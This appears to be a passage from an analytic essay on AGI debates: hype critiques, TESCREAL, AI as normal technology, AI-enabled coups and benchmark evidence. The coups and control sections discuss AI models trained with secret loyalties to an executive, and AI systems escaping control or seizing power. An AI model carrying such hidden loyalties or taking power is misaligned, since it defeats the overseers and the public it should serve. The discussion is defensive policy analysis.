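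O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, executives describe AGI as if it were a natural force, journalists report each improvement in a chatbot as a step towards it, and governments hold back from regulating for fear of handicapping their own companies. He also finds it suspicious that forecasters have so often put AGI five to twenty years away, which is near enough to justify investing now and far enough away to postpone accountability. This pattern fits much of the field's history, but it fits the recent forecasts of DeepMind's founders less well. Legg has forecast 2028 since 2011, and Hassabis moved his estimate closer during 2026.

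If AGI is enormously important and certain to come, the people who know how to build it appear indispensable. Some critics think that warnings of human extinction strengthen this impression by casting AI companies as reluctant guardians. O'Sullivan notes that the guardian's role requires "massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority".

As the builders of AGI gain standing, other people lose it. AI Now gives the examples of nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI and parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms. A general intelligence would supposedly make their knowledge of wards and schools obsolete. AI Now also cites a paper in *Nature* that announced more than forty new materials from an AI-driven laboratory. Two materials chemists soon pointed out systematic errors in the work, which suggests that AI experts still need to listen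 to specialists in other fields.

The way people describe AI can also shift responsibility. Rehak objects to saying that AI systems "act" or "decide" because this draws attention away from the companies and public bodies that build, buy and use them. A claimant who hears that "the AI" refused a benefit may not think to ask which official chose the system. The objection matters in practice even if Rehak is wrong to deny these systems any agency.

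O'Sullivan uses OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 to show who holds power when the story about AGI conflicts with financial interests. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission gave way to profit. But Microsoft's money and the employees' threat brought Altman back, so the episode is better evidence of the power of investors than of the power of the AGI story.

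Finally, AGI takes attention and money that could have gone elsewhere. O'Sullivan mentions warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and time their breaks, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who watch violent and abusive material so that AI can learn to filter it. He argues that reforming a warehouse looks quaint if all work is about to disappear. Researchers who might have worked on making AI explain its decisions instead join laboratories that build ever larger language models.

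He also describes AI projects with different aims. The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand treat data as a collective resource that nobody may use without the community's consent. Some unions have negotiated contract clauses on the software used to manage their members and pushed for the right to audit it. These projects do not need AGI, and they seem small compared with it.

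O'Sullivan's claim that attention to AGI distracts from present harms is plausible, but he mostly assumes it. One of his examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The order dealt with civil rights and labour, but its strictest requirements applied to the largest models, whose developers had to share technical information with the government and show that they stayed within safety limits. O'Sullivan reads this as political energy going to speculative systems. Yet the companies that talk most about AGI were the ones that had to meet those requirements, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that such talk produces minimal regulation. He also concedes that the European Union's AI Act covers both present harms and the risks of future models, so legislators can deal with both.

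Some critics weaken their case by tying it to what machines supposedly cannot do. AI Now relied on a survey from early 2025 in which 76 percent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who hold that AI cannot create anything and only remixes what people have made. That claim has become harder to defend as AI systems have helped mathematicians prove new results. The argument about power doesn't depend on it, because a company can use an exaggerated promise to win exemptions even if its product is excellent.

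### Why promises attract money

The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about future technologies change what people do now. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises the field's main finding, which is that a promise can attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true. Suppose investors believe AGI is five years away. They fund a company that trains large models, and researchers join it because it has the most computers. The company's next model is better as a result, which persuades more investors. AI research has worked this way from the beginning. According to Rehak, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to raise research funds.

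This theory fits uneasily with the view that AGI is only a story. If promises help to bring about what they describe, belief in AGI may help make AGI possible. But the theory doesn't imply that every promise will succeed. The American computing programme of the 1980s that AI Now compares with the present boom failed despite a grand promise, a fear of Japanese competition and a billion dollars of public money. The theory does explain why money and people may gather in a few places before anyone knows whether a promise is true. O'Sullivan adds that the public may bear the cost of half-used data centres if the promise fails, while private investors keep the gains if it succeeds.

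Belsunces Gonçalves explains that the promise of AGI has lasted because it is vague. Ordinary hype about a product or a breakthrough usually rises and then disappoints within a short time. A narrow technology such as insulin has trouble recovering from failure because everyone knows what it was supposed to do. But a company that promises AGI and fails to build a reliable legal adviser can say that its real goal was always an automated scientist.

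Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for hype that lasts because many uncertainties support it at once. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Others concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Uncertainty about timing, for example, lets promoters describe AGI as imminent when they want investment and as distant when someone asks for results.

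Promoters make AGI seem real, despite its uncertainty, by using what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions. These are imagined technologies that appear in scenarios, prototypes and technical papers. Readers don't recognise them as fiction because they come with the authority of science. Facts can make these fictions more convincing. In a 2020 paper on scaling laws, OpenAI reported that larger models performed better, and ChatGPT's success then made the more distant promise of AGI easier to believe.

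Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital plays a large part in this. Investors fund companies with no immediate profits in the hope of exponential growth, which encourages founders to overpromise. Altman spent more than half of his career in venture capital. Another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers an identity system for a world full of AI, so he has a stake in both a possible problem and a proposed solution.

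Deep hype is a good name for promises about AGI that nobody can check, but some can be checked. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes Legg's forecast for 2028 and a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Anyone can check Legg's forecast when its date arrives, unless he changes the definition first. Amodei's is harder to check because he added that it might take much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that the ambiguity about AGI's economic value "is no accident", but relies on public statements as evidence. Those can show that the ambiguity helps the companies, but not that they create it deliberately, because honest researchers facing a truly uncertain technology would also disagree about what it will be worth and when it will come.

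The other main idea behind this argument is the sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared picture of a desirable future brought about by technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept to compare countries, including the United States and South Korea, which attached different national hopes to nuclear power. An imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live as well as a forecast, and institutions have to keep presenting it in public. Once it is well established, people stop noticing that they could have chosen a different future.

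Barkett applies the idea to private companies. Voters could in principle remove the politicians who promoted nuclear power through the American government's "Atoms for Peace" programme in the 1950s, but they can't remove the head of an AI company who describes humanity's future on a personal website.

### Two essays by Altman and Amodei

Barkett tests this account on two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (23 September, about a thousand words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October, about ten times as long). The two men run competing companies and differ in public style and attitude to risk, so Barkett reasons that any deep similarity between the essays probably comes from the position their companies share. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which involves reading a text closely to see how its wording, emphasis and omissions serve the interests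 of the institution behind it, and finds four rhetorical operations in both essays.

- Self-exemption means rejecting the role of prophet and then playing it. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan and cure most mental illness.
- Teleological naturalization presents AGI as the next stage of history and leaves out the choices that companies and investors made. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of disputed research in the words "deep learning worked".
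- Qualified acknowledgment means admitting a risk and immediately making it seem minor. Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, but remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- Implicit indispensability makes a company seem necessary without mentioning its commercial interests. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and both use a "we" that can mean humanity or the company.

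The historical sequence of ages is Barkett's best example. Altman writes as if the Intelligence Age were a predetermined destination, and a reader could easily forget that governments might have chosen another route. But Altman also says that "human will" paves the path, which leaves some room for choice.

Barkett's evidence for self-exemption is stronger for Amodei than for Altman. In the example from Altman, he admits that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story" before turning to its tremendous benefits. He is admitting a risk and playing it down, which is qualified acknowledgment, and he doesn't reject the role of prophet. On Barkett's examples, then, the two essays share three operations, and only Amodei clearly uses the fourth, self-exemption.

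Barkett's idea of implicit indispensability has a different problem. Amodei's essay names Anthropic only twice, and Barkett takes this restraint as a way of making the company seem indispensable. But if Amodei had praised Anthropic on every page, a critic would have called that self-promotion, so this kind of reading is a weak test because critics can reach much the same verdict either way.

Barkett acknowledges other limits. Two texts are a small sample, and close reading can't show whether the essays persuaded anyone, so Barkett describes them only as attempts to establish an imaginary. Imitation or shared commercial pressures might explain part of the similarity. The study also has no comparison group. If the heads of drug companies or airlines write about the future in the same way, these operations are common in optimistic essays by chief executives and have little to do with AGI. Barkett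 suggests studying other AI companies, but essays from other industries would test this better.

A simpler explanation is that Altman and Amodei were reassuring investors and regulators. Barkett accepts that this is partly right but thinks the essays also help create a new role, the authorised steward of humanity's technological future. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays were only advertising. But if they help create the authority that the companies then exercise, Barkett thinks governments need forums where the companies have to argue openly as businesses, on equal terms with everyone else who has an interest. Barkett does not say that Altman and Amodei are wrong about what AGI will mean, so someone who accepts all their predictions could still support such forums.

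### TESCREAL and the ancestry of the idea

The accounts so far explain how a promise of AGI attracts money and authority, but not why people wanted to build AGI in the first place. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace that wish to a group of older beliefs, which they call TESCREAL. They coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the online magazine Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

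The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance humans, for instance by greatly extending their lives. Extropians and cosmists, whose views are nearly identical, want people to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as possible. Longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

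*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that much of the drive to build AGI rests on values from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that prejudices such as racism and ableism remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

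Other writers tell the history with less emphasis on eugenics. O'Sullivan starts with the nuclear strategists of the Cold War and the mathematicians who first imagined machines improving their own designs. He then follows the idea through online rationalist groups to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and to effective altruist donors, who paid for research and placed people in government. Adam Becker's book, which Lawfare reviewed, concentrates on the dream of an immortal future in space with unlimited energy. Becker thinks its proponents are badly wrong because they ignore physical limits.

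The obvious reply is that an idea's ancestry does not show it to be false. An early transhumanist's support for eugenics, for example, does not show whether a present-day effective altruist is right to buy malaria nets. *Against TESCREALISM*, a polemical blog post, compares the acronym to the label "Demotism", which groups democracy with fascism and communism because all three claim to represent the people. An opponent of democracy could then use the label to blame democrats for the crimes of dictators. The post also objects to treating eugenics as if it passed from one movement to the next like a virus.

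The reply is logically correct. Whether a machine can do the full range of human mental work depends on brains and computers, regardless of where the idea of AGI came from. But Gebru and Torres also make claims about causes and present attitudes, which the reply doesn't address. A movement's history can be a good reason to look for inherited assumptions, such as the belief that intelligence is a single quantity that can be used to rank minds. Gebru and Torres still need evidence about today's developers to show that they hold that belief and that it affects what they build.

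Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, is more generous and accepts part of the thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that people who delay AI have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will be among the most important influences on the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The acronym can help outsiders notice such shared assumptions.

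Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to treat the assumptions as one ideology that everyone in the group accepts. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. The group's members also want different policies, which a single political programme can't explain. Belsunces Gonçalves, who places AGI in a similar political tradition, notes that Goertzel opposes regulating AGI and distrusts both central governments and corporate monopolies, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky tend to favour centralised control.

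Shared beliefs may also matter less now than they did when AGI was an embarrassing ambition. O'Sullivan himself says that the present boom is really about profit. If he is right, investors would keep funding AGI even if every transhumanist lost interest. Both explanations could be true if believers started the work and investors later paid for most of it, but then the beliefs explain how the race began better than they explain its present size.

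Brennan thinks that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is nearly right when the danger is likely, because eight billion living people are reason enough to act, but it is less convincing when the danger is unlikely. In the formula p × B > C, counting trillions of possible future people makes B vastly larger, so a much smaller p can justify the same cost. Brennan answers that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and don't base their lives on one-in-a-billion chances, and that longtermist philosophers treat such arguments as paradoxes to solve. Torres would need to find decisions that someone defended by citing a tiny chance of an immense future, and Brennan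 says Torres has found little evidence of any.

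## Views that reject the choice between the two

Believers in AGI and its critics both think the idea matters a great deal, either as a goal or as a story. Some writers fit neither side. One group expects AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but doesn't expect anything in particular to happen when someone builds AGI. Another thinks AGI is close and fears that the machines themselves could let a few people rule without anyone else's help.

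### AI as a normal technology

The best-known members of the first group are Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who was a doctoral student there when they published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI's effects will depend on how people and institutions adopt it, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect its largest economic effects to take decades.

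"AI as Normal Technology," an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. In adoption, individuals and firms start using the products, and in diffusion, that use spreads more widely. Invention can be fast while the later stages stay slow, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because nobody could safely put huge numbers of partly trained cars on the road.

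Testing can also fail to reveal problems that appear only in use. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

Even a technology that works may bring little benefit until people reorganise their work around it. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

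In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could mistake the explosion, and the consequences were immediate. They think that no level of AI ability has similar significance, and that a system that reached an agreed level would still need years of adaptation before it changed much. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore be "not an actionable event". For example, a hospital manager would have no reason to change next year's staffing plan because of it.

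They find the test in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work, useful for describing impact, but they say it describes the state of the world and not a property of the machine. For instance, society won't let AI run large medical experiments on people by itself, so no AI can fully replace a medical researcher, however able it is. The list of valuable work also changes, because people move to other tasks when machines make the old ones cheap. OpenAI could solve this second problem by using the list of jobs from a certain date, but that wouldn't solve the first.

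Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A model that can write flawless software for a bank is capable, but it has power over the bank's payments only if someone lets it run them. They say Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" mixes the two. The definition includes proving theorems, which is a capability, along with ordering materials and giving people directions, which someone has to allow the model to do.

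Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, so they want to control how much power those capabilities give AI. Engineers already know several ways to do this, such as giving a program only the access it needs and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for example, that it won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

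This position overlaps with both main views. Narayanan and Kapoor say it "isn't crazy" to describe o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, as AGI. They imagine a more competent version that could beat any human at chess by downloading a chess program but would still fail at many real jobs. They could therefore grant the claim by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks in *Nature* that AGI is already here, and ask what follows from it.

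Like the critics, they distrust the AGI label, pointing out that AI companies have "enormous incentives" to declare some system AGI, perhaps because their valuations depend partly on that promise. They also call concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents. But they expect AI to be far more useful than Hanna and Bender do. They also mostly treat the fixation on AGI as a mistake encouraged by a bad analogy with the atomic bomb, whereas O'Sullivan treats it as a strategy.

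### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said in 2026

Narayanan now concedes much about what AI will be able to do. The abstract for his May 2026 talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026), says the possibility of AI automating most cognitive labour "is worth taking seriously". In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he goes further and predicts that AI will do any task in the economy that someone can specify precisely. People would keep work that isn't precisely specified, such as figuring out what to do next, because "unknown unknowns" would make them unwilling to leave it to AI. Human work would then survive mainly because people chose to keep some decisions, even if machines could make them.

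In July he gave a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, the runaway cycle associated with Vinge, and explained why he wasn't very worried about that possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August essay that, according to its title, presents early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

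Narayanan deserves credit for stating this condition, because readers can see what would count against his view. But it also makes the framework depend on a question that well-placed people disagree about. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on its successors. He thought one generation of AI might build the next by itself within one or two years. Narayanan and Kapoor have a second defence, which is that they believe products and institutions would still change at human speed even if methods improved without limit.

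Other people reject the threshold without sharing their whole outlook. The economist Tyler Cowen told an audience at Google DeepMind, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), that he was completely willing to accept very powerful AI but saw "a continuum rather than a discrete point". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is much more worried. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he considers AI's intelligence "jagged", very strong in some respects and weak in others, but thinks it may already have dangerous capabilities. A system that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if it fails at everyday tasks.

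### Whether slow effects make AI safe

The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a slow start doesn't show where AI will end up. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong forum post, calls their inference a non sequitur, because effects can arrive gradually at first and still become unlike those of any earlier technology. Amodei makes a similar objection about jobs, saying that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time". Farm workers could move to factories because farm machinery couldn't do factory work, but a machine with the full range of human mental abilities could also do the new jobs. Amodei expects startups to replace established companies that are slow to use AI.

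Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that startups face many of the same delays. A new hospital, for example, needs licences and has to test its equipment, but a new accounting firm has fewer obstacles, so Amodei's reply is stronger for some industries than others. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect the timing to vary widely between sectors.

Their argument is weaker on deliberate misuse, a problem the journalist Derek Thompson raised in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). As Kapoor and Narayanan describe it, Thompson accepts their account of the economy but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities make it abnormal and justify extraordinary action by governments. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For example, a criminal can use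 a good hacking tool the day they get it.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the danger from misuse of AI depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs to expose its flaws, have long found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to repeat this success by helping hospitals and schools find their weaknesses, and by improving the screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They call this approach resilience. The alternative, nonproliferation, tries to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. They expect it to delay the spread of such models by a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up with the most capable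 closed ones.

Slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs, but their view of safety depends separately on defenders keeping up. They admit that governments have done little to help defenders and that AI might upset the balance between attack and defense for a time, as internet worms once did. They also allow that restricting access could help in the short run, and a few months' delay might be worth more than they suggest if hospitals used it to repair their systems.

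### Fear of AGI as a reason for state control

Kapoor and Narayanan also think that drastic restrictions would be dangerous. To stop capable models from spreading, a government would need to license them and restrict open-weight releases, and it might go on to control the movement of researchers. They fear "a permanent expansion of government powers" over what people can build and publish, because other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses will follow AI. They cite the US government's attempts to control encryption, which included export controls and a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

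Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that the idea of AGI misdirects policy and encourages sweeping state control. He traces the idea to three mistaken beliefs: that a machine's intelligence can be general without limit, that machines will have human motives such as self-preservation, and that superior intelligence brings unlimited physical power. A government that held all three beliefs might consider almost any control over computing justified. If AGI is a myth, as Mueller says, governments can instead make rules for particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients or approving loans.

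Mueller agrees with the AI Now Institute that AGI is a myth with political effects, but he worries that it helps governments regulate too much, while AI Now worries that it helps companies escape regulation. Both could be right, since claims of enormous stakes can justify exempting companies from rules or restricting them, as a bill to ban superintelligence would. A government could even do both, lightly regulating a few approved companies while keeping out new competitors.

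However, a belief can invite excessive control and still be true. Some dangers also don't depend on any of Mueller's three mistakes. An AI system could help a general carry out a coup just by obeying orders that soldiers might refuse, and it wouldn't need motives of its own or unlimited power to do so.

### Rulers who no longer need anyone's help

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine that danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They start from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. A ruler needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state, and many other people to keep working, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, for instance, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that controlled them could ignore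 such refusals.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three conditions that would make such a coup more likely. The first is that leaders replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. A head of state might order military robots to obey the president and not the courts. The second is that AI systems have secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company could train a model that appears to work normally but serves the executive's interests, and that model might then help build later models with the same hidden loyalty. The third is that a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which could give them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists and hackers that their opponents couldn't match.

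The proposed remedies follow from these conditions. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, and let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties. Governments could make sure no single person commands all military systems, and several institutions could have access to the best models so they could check one another. These measures are meant to preserve the old check on rulers by making machines refuse some orders, as a conscientious officer would, and by keeping more people involved.

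Amodei makes much the same argument about governments. He writes that present autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He fears "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", with a handful of people able to operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He worries most about China's Communist Party, followed by democracies competitive in AI, then other undemocratic states with large data centres, and then AI companies. He concedes that it is awkward to say this last part as the head of an AI company. He says that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be enough for companies that control powerful AI.

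Amodei also describes how ordinary people could lose power without any use of military force. They have influence in a democracy partly because the economy can't run without them, so strikes and lost taxes matter to governments. If AI did most of the work, a small group with enormous wealth might control policy while everyone else had no economic leverage. Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, which came to about 2 percent of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January 2026. Amodei imagines AI and related companies earning $3 trillion a year and being worth $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions.

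This is the older worry that Gubrud expressed in 1997, and it differs from the power claim. For Davidson, Finnveden, Hadshar and Amodei, the danger comes from machines that can replace people, so it grows as the believers' predictions come true. If AGI were only a story, a president who dismissed the army and relied on AI would have no working army. The critics have more to say about the present, when the companies are already gaining money and influence. Amodei has some sympathy with that concern. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he thought had happened "almost by accident".

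### Who would control the machines

Some people who expect AGI doubt that its owners would end up with the power. *Keep the Future Human*, an online essay, agrees that companies want AGI because it could replace workers, whose pay is a substantial part of the roughly $100 trillion world economy. It also describes governments and companies as racing for power. But it argues that no human institution could reliably control superintelligence, so the winners of the race might lose their power to the machines.

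A similar dispute appears in the comments on *AI-enabled coups*. If an AI took over a country and then handed power to the person who had ordered the takeover, that would suggest that people had learned to control AI. One commenter replied that a coup would also make it easier for disobedient AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and couldn't easily have other people monitor them. Both outcomes are reasons to prevent a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument requires AI that is obedient enough to be useful to a plotter, but the AI doesn't have to stay obedient forever.

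A different objection is that nobody will have the best AI to themselves for long. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI methods to spread quickly between countries, because hundreds of thousands of specialists know how to build models and most work for private companies. Amodei replies that the leader might use AI to build better AI and keep increasing its lead. He adds that even if several countries had equally good AI, each government could use its own to repress its people. The second reply seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on runaway progress. A foreign rival's AI wouldn't protect demonstrators from their own government's drones. Widely available AI might help them a little, but probably not against a state that owned most of the drones and data centres.

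Amodei can also be accused of profiting from his own warning. Quartz described his essay as delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". His remedies include refusing to sell advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and supplying AI to the defence agencies of democracies, which would give Anthropic customers. His claim that an authoritarian country must not reach self-improving AI first also describes a race like the one that O'Sullivan says makes caution look reckless. But Amodei asks for close scrutiny of AI companies and higher taxes on great wealth, possibly including a tax aimed at AI companies. His interests are a good reason to examine the chip policy separately from the argument about soldiers, whose soundness does not depend on who makes it.

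Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people can prevent an AI-enabled coup by deciding how much power to give AI. A society acting together can do that, but the person deciding may be a president or general who is planning a coup. The business incentives that they expect to discourage careless use of AI wouldn't stop someone who wanted the machines to obey only one person. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Their analysis therefore doesn't directly address the case that most worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, although its advice to decentralise power would help.

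## What would count as evidence for each view

Believers and critics often cite the same facts. OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power can look like a sign that AGI is close or that talking about AGI raises money. Deciding in advance what would count as evidence for each view helps readers avoid interpreting every fact as support for the view they already hold.

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if the first makes it more probable than the second does. Philosophers call this the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* measures the strength of the evidence by dividing one probability by the other:

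likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

P(E | H) is the probability of observing E if hypothesis H is true. How strongly E favors one view over the other depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two views, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09 give evidence exactly as strong as probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change anyone's mind.

The law compares hypotheses that can't both be true. The reality claim and the power claim can both be true, so each must be compared with its own denial. *Teaching Process Tracing*, a 2011 supplement for political science students, gives similar advice about causes that work independently of each other, where evidence for one doesn't test the other.

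### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI will arrive within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. To account for new evidence, they multiply those odds by its likelihood ratio.

The chief executive of an AI company now announces that AGI is near. The chance of such an announcement might be 95 percent if AGI is near and 90 percent if it isn't, since the executive would still have investors to impress and might be sincerely mistaken. The ratio of 95 to 90 is about 1.06, which raises the probability that AGI is near from 20 percent to 21 percent.

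The next example is a retired computer scientist who owns no shares in AI companies and doesn't consult for them. Two years ago, this person published ten predictions of difficult things AI systems would be able to do by now, and all ten have come true. Suppose the chance of that was 40 percent if AGI is near and 10 percent if it isn't. The ratio of 4 turns the original odds of 1 to 4 into even odds, which raises the probability that AGI is near from 20 percent to 50 percent.

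With the same numbers, an executive who declined to make an announcement would provide useful evidence. The chance of no announcement is 5 percent if AGI is near and 10 percent if it isn't, so the absence of one would halve the odds that AGI is near and lower the probability to about 11 percent.

The scientist's forecasts count as evidence mainly because they are accurate. An executive's accurate forecasts would count too, but a company can publish many forecasts and advertise only the successful ones, or predict something it can decide to make happen. Someone with nothing to sell has less reason to do either. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests in *Experts* (2001) that a track record may be the best evidence an outsider can get, because outsiders can often check a forecast they could never have made. Few people can calculate that a solar eclipse will occur in Santa Fe in April 2130, but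 anyone there on the day can see whether it does.

The same forecast from ten executives may be little better evidence than it is from one. Goldman shows that a second speaker adds nothing if they are as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Executives who study the same charts and court the same investors may come close to meeting that condition. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's result does hold for a speaker who echoes others regardless of the truth, but real people rarely do that. An engineer who repeats a forecast after thinking hard about which forecaster to trust adds some judgement.

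### The tests

| Claim | What to examine | Would favour the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | New tasks | One system succeeds at many kinds of task that nobody prepared it for | Success disappears when tasks are new or slightly altered |
| Reality | The economy | Output grows much faster while needing less human work | Supposedly general systems are in wide use for years without such effects |
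| Reality | Independent judgement | People without a stake apply a definition fixed in advance and agree that a system meets it | Such people keep reaching different verdicts on the same system |
| Power | Definitions | Companies change their definitions when the change benefits them financially | Definitions follow new findings, even at a cost to the companies |
| Power | Privileges | Officials grant money or exemptions expressly because of AGI | Similar industries get the same treatment without an AGI story |
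| Power | Concentration | A few firms hold more of the market than economies of scale explain | Ordinary costs explain the number and size of the firms |

### Testing the reality claim

New tasks are a good test because a system that had only memorised answers would usually fail them, but it is hard to make sure that the tasks are new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of puzzle games designed for this purpose. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which limits the help a system can get from what it has read. The designers also checked whether games were too similar to each other. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

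A model can score well on a test through practice rather than general ability, even when the questions are secret. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles like the published examples, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. A secret puzzle may then closely resemble one the model has practised. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. One clue was that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the tests. *Continual-ARC* (2026) makes such practice less useful by giving every verified run its own private set of puzzles, with either 50 new rules or 25 new games.

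A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the system has learned the skill. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether a system that has worked out a puzzle's rule can reuse it in closely related ways. For instance, a person who realises that a puzzle involves mirror images can usually also spot a wrong answer.

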